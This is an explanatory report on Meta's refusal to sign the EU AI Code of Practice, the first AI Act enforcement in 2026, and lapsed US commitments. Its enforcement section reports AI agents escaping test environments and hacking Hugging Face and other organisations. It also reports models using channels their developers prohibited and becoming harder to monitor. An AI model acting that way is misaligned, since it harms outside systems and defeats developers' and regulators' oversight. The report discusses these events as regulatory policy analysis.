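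The merger may also have raised the maximum fine the company could face in Europe. If the Commission counted the whole group's turnover, the maximum would now depend partly on revenue from rockets and satellite internet. SpaceX's losses wouldn't lower it, because profit isn't part of the calculation.

The prospectus names the AI Act among the laws that could raise costs, delay new systems or force the company to change or remove features, including Grok's less restricted modes. Swift (2026) reported in August, in *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*, that SpaceX has since set aside more than $350 million for probable litigation costs across the group. The disputes Swift described include cases over intellectual property and Grok's sexualised images.

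## Why Meta refused

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global policy, said in February 2025 that the company would not sign the draft Code then under discussion. On 18 July, eight days after the Commission published the final text, he said Meta would not sign that either. Both times his main complaint was that the Code went beyond the AI Act. In papers it gave German officials, Meta objected more broadly that the Act should not regulate general-purpose models at all.

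### From the draft to the final text

Kaplan, who had recently taken over from Nick Clegg, told a Meta event in Brussels on 4 February 2025 that the Code added rules that "go beyond the AI Act in ways that are, frankly, unworkable" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta top official warns penalising US companies will not make EU competitive*). He limited the refusal to "the current draft", the second of three, so Meta could still have signed a later version. He also complained of "unnecessary hurdles" for Western open-source models (Stieffatre, 2025, *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"*).

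Others in the industry also criticised the Code at this stage. Stieffatre notes that eight digital-sector lobby groups had told the Commission in January that the Code would add requirements the Act didn't contain. Nover reports in *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe* that Google publicly criticised the Code in the same month as Kaplan.

In May, Meta sent the German digital ministry and members of parliament a paper calling for a pause of at least two years in the AI Act. Its German subsidiary discloses such papers in the German parliament's lobbying register (Bundestag, 2026). Meta called the Code's problems "emblematic of the issues with the AI Act itself" and argued that fixing the draft would not solve them. The experts writing the Code had no power to change the law, so it's doubtful that any revision could have satisfied Meta by July.

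Kaplan announced the final decision on LinkedIn. TipRanks' *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says* reproduces the post, which made four claims:

- The Code creates "legal uncertainties for model developers".
- Some of its measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".
- It will "throttle" frontier AI in Europe and "stunt" European companies that want to build on it.
- Forty-four of Europe's largest businesses had called on the Commission to "Stop the Clock".

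### What the European companies had asked for

In the letter Kaplan cited, the European companies called for a two-year pause in the duties for high-risk uses and general-purpose models. They complained that EU rules were unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex, and wanted time for them to be simplified. The letter came out on 3 July 2025, a week before the Code. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business coalition led by the investment firm General Catalyst, has published the text.

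The letter mentions the Code once, as "much anticipated", and gives its absence as a reason for delay, because the companies had to prepare for the new duties without it. Kaplan wrote that Meta shared these businesses' concerns about "over-reach", but they had not accused the Code of that. Two of the AI developers among them, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, later signed it.

Kaplan also seems to have got some names wrong. He listed Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and BNP. The initiative's copy of the letter, which now has 58 signatories, includes Airbus and BNP Paribas but not Bosch, SAP or Siemens. It also includes Siemens Energy, a separate company, which may explain one of the errors. The figure of 44 matches the Financial Times count repeated in SiliconANGLE's *Europe's biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU's landmark AI Act* (2025). The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay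 AI rules* (2025) counted 46 executives, so the list was probably still growing.

Roland Busch, the chief executive of Siemens, said he had declined to sign a letter asking for a delay because it didn't go far enough, according to Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP*. He may not have meant the initiative's letter, because Business Today's *Siemens And SAP Chiefs Slam EU AI Laws For Hampering Innovation* (2025) describes one signed by Alphabet and Meta, neither of which appears on the initiative's list. Either there was a second letter or reporters mixed up the signatories. Kaplan was right that Busch and SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, were unhappy with Europe's AI rules, since both wanted them revised. But they were especially concerned about access to data, and Busch used the word "toxic" about a different law, the Data Act.

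Some governments also wanted a pause. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reports that Poland raised the idea in June and that the Czech Republic asked for a pause of at least two years. Civil society groups opposed any delay. Their letter, EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), pointed to long-standing criticism that industry had too much influence over the Code, roughly the opposite of Meta's complaint.

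### Whether the Code goes beyond the Act

Kaplan's July post didn't name any of the measures he objected to. In a paper sent to the German economy ministry on 5 September 2025, which is also in the Bundestag register, Meta objected to outside evaluation, the copyright rules and the treatment of models whose weights anyone can download. The table compares the Act and the Code on each.

| | What the Act requires | What the Code adds or specifies | Does the Code go further? |
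|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Article 55: evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | Independent external evaluators must take part, with two exceptions | Yes |
| Copyright | Article 53: have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rights reservations | Rules for crawlers, automatic notices to rightsholders and a contact for complaints | In some details |
| Open weights | Article 55: assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development, release or use | Consider how others can be expected to build on the model | Hardly |

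Meta's case is strongest on outside evaluation. It describes the Act as intentionally not requiring third-party testing before release, which is a fair reading. Article 55 requires adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but doesn't specify who must do it. Recital 114, in the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to "internal or independent external testing". The legislators evidently considered outside testers and left the choice open, while the Code takes most of that choice away from signatories.

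Meta also warned that giving outsiders access to versions with fewer safeguards would create "vulnerabilities towards adversaries". That is a reasonable worry about a model kept on a company's own servers, because each additional person with access is another possible source of leaks. The argument is weaker for Llama, the family of models Meta was releasing for download, because anyone with the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The Code also accepts a public download as one way of giving researchers access.

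On copyright, Meta objected to hard obligations replacing the "best efforts" language of earlier drafts. But Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers to "identify and comply with" rights reservations, and does not mention best efforts. Meta also found the requirement to respect "other appropriate machine-readable protocols" besides robots.txt vague. The Act is at least as open-ended, since it requires companies to use "state-of-the-art technologies" to identify reservations. The Code narrows this to protocols that standards bodies have adopted, or that are technically workable and widely used.

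The Act doesn't mention automatic notices about crawlers, so the Code does add a requirement. The burden looks small, though, because a company can meet the requirement with a web feed that people subscribe to.

On open weights, Meta objected that the Code appears to make developers responsible for risks from systems other people build on their models. Llama had more than a billion downloads, and Meta argued that it couldn't track or anticipate every integration. That is true, but the Code covers only reasonably foreseeable uses. A developer can foresee that someone will connect a capable coding model to hacking tools, even without knowing who. Meta's main disagreement here is with the law, because the Act already covers risks from a model's "use".

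Article 53 of the law exempts open-source developers from most of the documentation duties, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The exemption doesn't cover systemic-risk models. The Code also makes a few allowances. For example, signatories no longer have to protect a model's weights once they have published them, and an open-source developer can warn users against copyright infringement in the model's documentation instead of its terms of use.

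Developers like Meta still face a difficulty because they release their models' weights. A company that runs its own model can see suspicious requests and add new safeguards, but no developer can recall weights that people have already downloaded. An open-weight developer therefore has to find more of the risks before release. But it would have this problem under any law that made developers responsible for severe risks.

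The Commission answers the charge of overreach by saying that the Code adds no obligations to the Act. Strictly speaking, that's right, because a company can decline to sign and test its models another way. The Code also had reason to be detailed, since under Article 56 codes should cover the measures and procedures for assessing and managing systemic risks, and a code that merely repeated Article 55 would have been of little use. But if Meta does the gap analysis the Commission suggests, it will still have to justify using only its own testers.

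Some of the Act's negotiators thought the Code asked for too little. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they objected to its optional treatment of fundamental rights and wrote that "this was never the intention of the trilogue agreement", the final deal between Parliament, the member states and the Commission. Kaplan's "far beyond" therefore describes outside evaluation and a few copyright details much better than it describes the Code as a whole.

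### Legal uncertainty and harm to European companies

Meta's other claims are harder to test, partly because much of what it called uncertain is in the Act itself. In October 2025 it complained to the Commission that the Act demands an "adequate level of cybersecurity" without defining one, and that international standards set no deadlines for responding to incidents. The Code supplies some of what was missing, including a minimum list of attackers to guard against and deadlines for reporting incidents. It is therefore difficult to argue that signing would have left Meta less certain of its duties, though a company can consistently think the law too vague and the Code too demanding.

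In its September paper, Meta raised a more specific concern. It interpreted the Commission's guidelines as allowing fines after August 2026 for failings in the previous year, and questioned whether such fines would be legal. The Commission had offered signatories extra reassurance about that first year, so by refusing to sign, Meta gave up some protection against that risk.

Any harm to European companies that build on Meta's models would be mostly indirect. A Spanish start-up that uses Llama in a customer-service chatbot doesn't take over Meta's duty to test the model for systemic risks, but it could lose out if Meta withheld its best models from Europe. Llama 4's terms, published in April 2025, already did not give companies based in the EU the right to use its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. But that was three months before the final Code, and Meta had earlier attributed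 similar restrictions to uncertainty about data protection law.

Meta put the cost of the Act's duties in the "millions of Euros per model release", plus tens of full-time technical staff. That could be a serious obstacle for a start-up, but few start-ups train systemic-risk models. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $165 billion, so the direct cost can't have been a major reason to refuse. Meta might have worried more about delays to its releases.

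### Other reasons Meta may have had

The best-documented reason is that Meta opposed the AI Act, the law behind the Code. Its October 2025 submission, also in the Bundestag register, asked the EU to delete Chapter V of the Act, which covers general-purpose models. Meta wanted the law to regulate what people do with AI instead of the underlying technology, and dismissed the existing rules as "safety theater".

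The submission's strongest argument was about the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Meta pointed out that a very large model built for translation might pose little danger, while a smaller one trained for influence operations could do real harm. It added that efficient Chinese models such as DeepSeek's R1 had come close to the best American ones with far less computing power. The Act allows exceptions for models above and below the threshold, which partly answers this objection. But someone has to make a case for each exception, so a poor threshold would still cause a lot of unnecessary work.

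If Meta hoped to get rid of the Act's whole chapter on general-purpose AI, signing a guide to that chapter may have looked like accepting it. That is an inference, but it fits Meta's decision not to sign any part of the Code, whereas xAI signed one chapter. The September paper names no problem with the Code's Transparency chapter. The "transparency template" it criticizes is the Commission's separate form for the training summary. Still, Google also had complaints about the Act and signed the Code, so disliking the law didn't force a company to refuse.

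Meta was also concerned about its open-weight releases. It had raised the subject in an earlier open letter with companies including Ericsson and Spotify, which GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws* describes, and it came up again in Kaplan's February remarks and the September paper. Mistral, however, signed the code even though it also releases open weights. Meta probably stood to gain less from signing than any other large developer because it had few paying customers for its models to reassure. Meta has not given this reason; it is inferred from the company's business.

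Less evidence links the refusal to Meta's disputes under the DMA. The Commission fined Meta in April 2025, three months before Kaplan's post, and the company may have been unwilling to cooperate as a result. However, Kaplan's post mentions neither the fine nor the DMA, and Meta had objected to the Code before the fine. Google signed despite its own long-running disputes with the Commission.

Meta openly sought Washington's help against European regulation. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said he would work with Trump to push back on countries trying to rein in social media platforms. A few weeks later, Kaplan told the Munich Security Conference that Meta "won't hesitate" to involve the US government if Europe discriminated against it (Jackson, 2025, *Meta Will Escalate Any Concerns of Unfair E.U. Regulation to Trump*).

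It's documented that Meta wanted the administration's support, but the idea that it rejected the Code to please the administration is only an inference, and the timing counts against it. Kaplan first refused a week before Vance's speech in Paris and more than two months before the US mission's letter about the Code. A sympathetic government may have made refusing feel safer, but Meta most likely refused because it objected to the law and would have gained little from signing.

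### What the refusal did not change

Meta still has to comply with the Act, and Kaplan told the Munich conference that the company would always work within the laws Europe had passed. TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* lists Llama among the models the safety chapter concerns. By Meta's figures, training the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold for systemic risk.

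Even Meta's smaller models may not get the open-source exemption. The Commission published its guidelines on the general-purpose rules on the day Kaplan announced the refusal (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). Under these guidelines, a licence isn't open-source if it restricts use by companies above a certain number of users. Llama's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, so Meta probably has to document its smaller models in full.

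Because Llama 4 came out in April 2025, Meta has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance. The Muse models that succeeded Llama are too recent for that extension, so any that Meta offers in the EU must comply from the day they are released there.

Because Meta didn't sign the Code, it has to show the AI Office that it complies with the AI Act by alternative adequate means, and its safety framework is an obvious place to start. When Meta first published the framework in February 2025, it covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of control or harmful manipulation, which the Code also requires signatories to cover. Article 55 of the Act doesn't name these four risks, so Meta could argue that a narrower list is enough for a particular model. But it should expect questions about loss of control and harmful manipulation if it hasn't added them since. The Act doesn't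 require Meta to publish its explanation to the AI Office, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well Meta complies.

Meta also kept trying to change the rules. In its entry in the Bundestag's *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI* (2025), current at the end of June 2026, Meta still asked for revisions to the Code, the guidelines and the training-summary template. An unsigned paper, *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, may be Meta's, since its reference number matches the date of a March 2026 update to the company's register entry. The paper asked the EU to postpone the general-purpose duties until at least August 2028, but the AI Omnibus left them on schedule.

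### The code Meta did sign

Meta has signed other EU codes. It signed one on disinformation in 2022, and by the end of July 2026 the Commission listed it as a signatory of the code on marking AI-generated content. Signing the marking code doesn't help Meta show that it meets Articles 53 and 55.

The marking code probably suited Meta better. Facebook and Instagram already label some AI-generated images, and marking content doesn't require a company to bring in outside evaluators or send the AI Office a report on a model's dangers. The code also deals with what AI systems produce, which fits Meta's argument that Europe should regulate how people use AI.

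A year after rejecting the general-purpose Code, Meta signed another European AI code, while Trump was still attacking EU technology rules. This suggests that showing loyalty to Washington was not its main reason for refusing the first one.

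## What the first months of enforcement meant for signatories and non-signatories

In the first four months after its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, the Commission appears to have used only the mildest one, requesting information. It wrote to dozens of companies. The only American ones it is known to have named are OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the full Code. Their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during testing that summer, and these incidents became the first real test of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

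### The powers, from questions to fines

Before August 2026, the AI Office relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. In May it wanted to examine new models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI offered access to one, but Anthropic had not offered access to another, Mythos, after four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos directly. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that from August information requests and, where necessary, access to models would "become mandatory", Agence Europe reported.

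The table lists the new powers roughly in order of severity.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | August and November |
| Model evaluation | Order access to a model and test it | None |
| Corrective measures | Require the provider to comply or to reduce a risk | None |
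| Market restriction | Have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled in the EU | None |
| Fine | Impose a penalty of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | None |

The Commission doesn't have to use its enforcement powers one by one. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) allows it to use its other powers before it opens the formal proceedings that can end in a fine. In urgent cases, it can also impose interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is prima facie evidence of an infringement. A fine takes longer because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply.

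When the Commission evaluates a model, it can ask for the source code, the weights and access to the servers the model runs on, and its access can go beyond what the company gives its own staff. It can also tell the company to switch off any logging of what the Commission does with the model, since those logs could reveal what it was looking for. The Commission can have independent experts do the testing, but it has to consider any contracts they had with the company during at least the previous 12 months.

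The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first tool of choice. The Commission expects these talks to intensify after 2 August, and the office may use its formal powers where they "are not sufficient". A formal request therefore suggests that the office either had no such talks with a company or did not learn enough from them.

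The AI Office is also short of staff. About 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety in the months before August, according to Agence Europe, and AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that 38 more would join to monitor companies. Even if all 38 worked on safety, the total would be about 78. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office therefore has good reason to start with written questions, which leave most of the work to the companies.

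### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. A law-firm briefing on Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but that date probably comes from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quotes. Mätzler's date is more likely, because he writes that his firm saw the AI Office's supervision first-hand.

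There were two sets of requests:

- The first went to developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they secure their models, how they use external evaluators and how they monitor models after release.
- The second went to companies that had not published a summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. It asked for the summary and for an explanation of how they comply with EU copyright law.

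Mondaq says the second set alone went to more than 30 companies, while Boursorama gives that figure for both sets together. Few companies have systemic-risk models, so in either case most recipients were probably answering questions about training data and copyright.

The conditions for the second set suggest that a company that had published no summary but was talking to the AI Office avoided a formal request, at least in this round. Signatories were less likely to receive one because they have regular contact with the office through the Signatory Taskforce. But a company could hold informal talks without signing the code.

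Sources differ on whether the recipients had to answer the August requests, but they were almost certainly obliged to. The requests concerned models and so came under Article 91, and a provider that ignores a request under that article risks the same maximum fine as for other infringements. According to Mätzler, the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that a company may decline to answer a "simple" request under a different provision, which covers certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises, though a misleading answer can bring a fine.

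### OpenAI and Anthropic

In mid-July 2026, an AI agent powered by two OpenAI models left OpenAI's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests.

On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents before the news became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials expected more information from the companies and left open whether to "follow up more formally". The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained to Soares that Europe's response to the OpenAI incident had been "silence".

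By September the Commission sounded less patient. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German site Heise, reported that a spokesman had told providers it was high time they put their affairs in order and got their most advanced models under control. He was responding to further reports that OpenAI's models had used websites and communication channels that the company's internal rules prohibited. The Commission was also building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on developers' reports.

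The Commission did not at first name the recipients of its information requests, as the Swiss news agency AWP noted. In October Virkkunen confirmed that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, and said that several Chinese companies had received similar requests (Таралеж's *ЕС търси информация от OpenAI и Antropik за скорошни кибератаки*). She named no company in a speech in Dublin on 14 October, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the same day that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks.

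Euronews added that the two companies had voluntarily handed over documents and that the AI Office sent its requests after judging these insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relayed this but noted that her outlet, The Next Web, had not independently verified it. The account is plausible because the officials had raised the possibility of a formal follow-up in July, and the Commission's stated policy is to use its powers when talks don't produce enough. If it's true, neither a full signature nor voluntary disclosure was enough to avoid a formal request.

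Virkkunen still described formal proceedings as a possible next step when she met journalists in Lisbon on 9 November, so "investigating" was too strong a word if it meant such proceedings. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the companies had answered the first requests and that the AI Office was analysing the replies. The Office had then sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions on 6 November.

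The new questions were more specific than those the office had asked in August, which were about general practices and which a company could answer by describing its policies. The office now asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which incidents had taken place in Europe. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the office also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response, and about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

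### Whether the Act covers a model under test

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a defence. According to Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, some lawyers argue that the AI Act applies only to models already on the market, not to models still being tested.

The Act's wording gives them a good deal of support. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development of AI models before they go on the market. Article 3, which defines a general-purpose AI model, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. On this reading, the Act's general-purpose rules do not yet cover a model that gets out of a laboratory, however much damage it does.

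Punto Informatico also quotes a Commission official who disagrees. The official accepted that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but argued that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, and cited the attack on Hugging Face as an example.

This makes practical sense, because a European company whose systems an AI agent has broken into is harmed just as much whether or not the model is on sale, but it's harder to find in the Act's text. The Act's duties depend on whether a company has placed a model on the market, which it does by supplying the model to others, and OpenAI wasn't supplying anything to Hugging Face. The official's test also seems easy to meet. Hugging Face is an American platform, so if an attack on it affects the EU market because Europeans use it, an attack on almost any large online service would too.

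The Commission could make better arguments. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. Providers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing a systemic-risk model, so the law evidently requires some action before release. The lawyers could reply that these duties concern models that are going to be released and don't turn every test into a regulated activity.

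A second argument depends on whether a company was running a safety test on a model it was already selling in Europe, which perhaps only the company knows. The exclusion covers testing before a model goes on the market, so it would not obviously apply to such a test.

The Commission could also avoid deciding whether the Act applies before a model is released in the EU. Suppose a model escapes from a test in July and its developer releases it in the EU in October. The developer must then show that the model's risks are acceptable, and the escape is highly relevant evidence, so the AI Office could demand a full account of it. This would work for any model that reaches the European market, but not for one that stays inside the company.

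The Commission can impose interim measures, and one of their purposes is to prevent a model from being made available. This suggests that the Commission expects to act before some releases, but its implementing rules can't extend the scope of the Act.

Only the EU's courts can settle the matter, and only if a company challenges the Commission. Punto Informatico wrote that the official's broad interpretation could lead to the first legal battles. OpenAI and Anthropic put off any such battle by answering the August requests.

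### Whether the companies reported the incidents in time

This argument is weaker for signatories, because the Code commits them to reporting serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, including development. An agent breaking into another company's systems also counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, for which signatories must send a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved. Both cases therefore very probably triggered the Code's reporting duty, whatever a court might decide about the Act.

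It's less certain that the companies met the five-day deadline. They did tell the Commission before the public, and Virkkunen confirmed in Lisbon that they had reported incidents. But in July the officials said only that the companies had informed them "bilaterally", which could mean anything from a formal report to a phone call. The five days would start only when a company learned of its model's involvement, which might be weeks after the intrusion. The public evidence doesn't show how many days passed between discovery and report.

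Virkkunen also told the journalists that the Commission had seen reports but lacked an overall picture, and that it had sometimes learned of incidents from the press. She thought this was partly because the companies didn't always know what their agents were doing.

If she's right, some of the missing reports may not have breached the five-day deadline, since a company can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. But that would suggest that the companies' monitoring, which the Code also requires, had failed. It would also explain why the AI Office asked about monitoring in August and for a count of incidents in November. When a company does know about an incident, the Code requires it to send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. The Commission should therefore have had a fairly complete account of the July cases by November. Its request for an overview suggests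 that the reports lacked detail, that there were more incidents than it had heard about, or both.

### How signatories, xAI and Meta fared

The known requests don't follow the companies' positions on the Code.

| Company | Position on the Code | Publicly confirmed requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Signed in full | One round in August, another in November |
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Signed in full | None |
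| xAI | Signed the safety chapter | None |
| Meta | Not signed | None |
| Several unnamed Chinese companies | No large Chinese developer has signed | Confirmed by Virkkunen in October |

A company in the table with no confirmed request may still have received one. Virkkunen said the safety questions went to the largest companies, which could easily include Google and Meta.

OpenAI and Anthropic most likely drew attention because their incidents made headlines around the world. According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta in remarks on 9 October to the AI Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Google has signed the Code and Meta hasn't, and neither is known to have received the detailed questions that the AI Office sent in November. The seriousness of an incident and the publicity around it seem to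 have mattered more than whether the company had signed the Code.

Signing may still have helped. OpenAI and Anthropic could answer the August questions about security, outside evaluators and monitoring from documents the Code already required them to write, while Meta would have had to explain its own methods. But nobody outside the AI Office can yet compare how long the answers took or how satisfied the office was with them.

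xAI is in an unusual position. Because it signed the safety chapter, it has the same five-day deadline as OpenAI for reporting a break-in by one of its models. The second set of requests concerned the subjects of the two chapters it didn't sign. Given its lawsuit against California's disclosure law, xAI would be an obvious recipient if it had neither published a training summary nor talked to the AI Office, but there is no public evidence that it received one. The Commission's known case against Musk's companies over Grok is under the Digital Services Act.

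Because Meta refused to sign the Code, it would have a little more freedom in a case like OpenAI's. It isn't bound by the five-day deadline and has made no promise about incidents during development. If one of its models escaped during a test, Meta could argue that the Act didn't apply and that it had nothing to report. OpenAI and Anthropic could make the same argument about the Act, but they would have to explain why they had signed a Code that covers development.

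The first months of enforcement also gave some support to Meta's complaint that the Code goes further than the law. In Lisbon, Virkkunen described using external experts to test very capable models as an obligation under the AI Act, although only the Code requires it. The difference matters far more to Meta, which did not sign the Code, than to signatories, because a regulator who believes the law requires external testing is unlikely to accept internal testing as an adequate alternative.

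Virkkunen was speaking to journalists, and a formal decision would have to rely on the text of the law. But Mätzler similarly says the AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Legally, a company that hasn't signed the Code has to comply with the Act, not with the chapters. If the AI Office doesn't make that distinction in practice, refusing to sign frees a company from fewer obligations than it seems to.

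### The position in December 2026

No formal proceeding or fine under the rules for general-purpose models had become public by early December. Before enforcement began, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind that appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years".

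Four months into enforcement, campaigners called on the Commission to follow its requests with the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They did so in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarised on 24 November. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain organised the letter, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell was among those who joined them. They also wanted the EU to verify what companies report, because the most demanding duties rely on the companies' own declarations. The OpenAI and Anthropic cases support the call for verification, since the Commission had to ask the companies how many incidents there had been.

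A fine for the July incidents seems unlikely. They happened before the Commission could impose fines, during the year in which it had promised to be patient with signatories, and the companies could argue that the Act didn't cover the tests. The Commission would have a stronger case over something that happened after 2 August, such as a misleading answer to one of its requests or a later incident that a company knew about and didn't report. The limitation period for penalties is five years, so the Commission also has plenty of time.

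The Trump administration doesn't seem to have objected publicly to the requests, although it had threatened a Section 301 investigation over the Google fine a month before the first ones went out. A request takes some staff time but costs a company no money if it answers properly, so it gives Washington less to attack than a fine of several hundred million euros. The subject of the requests may also have made a protest awkward, since several American states were investigating too, as Virkkunen noted in Lisbon, and members of Congress had responded to the Hugging Face attack by proposing that developers include a way to shut down their models.

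The EU was hoping for more cooperation from the United States. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, it renewed its push for a global agreement on AI in November, after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Ursula von der Leyen thought working with Congress offered an opportunity but would take time. Virkkunen was raising the subject in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, arguing that incidents like the Hugging Face attack often cross borders and are likely to happen again.

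## Whether European law has held companies to commitments that Washington dropped

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had required developers of the largest models to tell the federal government about their training and safety tests. The revocation didn't cancel the safety pledges that companies had made at the White House in July 2023, because those were the companies' own promises. The AI Act and the Code now cover much of the same ground as the order and the pledges, but there is little evidence that the companies would have given up these practices without the Act and the Code.

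### What Washington had asked for

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the 2023 pledges, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They promised to test their models before release, protect the models' weights and report publicly on what each major model could and couldn't do. According to the full text, which OpenAI also published, the pledges applied mostly to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2.

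The companies intended to keep the pledges until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, published in September 2023, contains the same clause. The clause doesn't specify American regulations, so a company could argue that the AI Act has ended its pledges, though none is known to have done so.

The executive order, by contrast, was compulsory. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. In section 4.2, the White House told the Commerce Department to make companies report their training plans, the security of their model weights and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until the department set its own criteria, the rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Section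 4.2 didn't require companies to keep a dangerous model off the market.

| | White House pledges, 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk testing | Before major releases | Report the results of tests | Before release, for four compulsory risks and any others identified |
| Sharing results with government | General promise to share information on risks | Compulsory, including during training | Model Report to the AI Office |
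| External evaluation | Promised | Not required of developers | Required, with two exceptions |
| Weight security | Limit access and guard against insiders | Report the protections in place | Protect against insiders and outside groups |
| Incident reporting | None, but rewards for people who find flaws | None for these developers | First report within 2 to 15 days |
| Published safety framework | None, but a public report on each major model | None | Summary, where necessary to assess or reduce risks |

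The Code is more demanding than either American text in most rows of the table. Neither American text set deadlines for reporting incidents, so the Code's deadlines don't preserve anything Washington dropped. The clearest loss in January 2025 was the US government's legal right to information about training and testing. The Code doesn't restore that right, and reports to the EU's AI Office are no substitute because the office must keep what it receives confidential.

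### What remains in the United States

The federal government still tests models, but only with the companies' agreement. The Commerce Department's testing centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated earlier agreements, which brought the number of leading developers taking part to five, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

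The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards so that testers can see what a model can do. This serious form of outside testing survived the revocation of the order, although a company can stop taking part.

The centre has since weakened. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it has been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and has no permanent leader. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has stopped publishing its research, and according to two former officials, its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

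In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine powerful new models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in the order he had revoked, although the new one concentrates on cybersecurity and its review is voluntary. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the new order an important step. Democratic lawmakers pointed out that the administration had earlier rejected some of the same provisions, according to CIO Dive.

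Outsiders can't judge how thorough the new reviews are. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later declined to release key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

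In at least one case, Washington has also intervened more forcefully than the Commission is publicly known to have done with any developer. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Federal policy has therefore become less predictable since January 2025, rather than uniformly more permissive.

### The case for a European anchor

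Anchoring means holding a company to a commitment through a law that its home government can't repeal. The idea builds on the Brussels effect, a term that Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, introduced in 2012 for the way EU rules shape company conduct elsewhere. She argued that a jurisdiction's rules spread through markets when five conditions hold:

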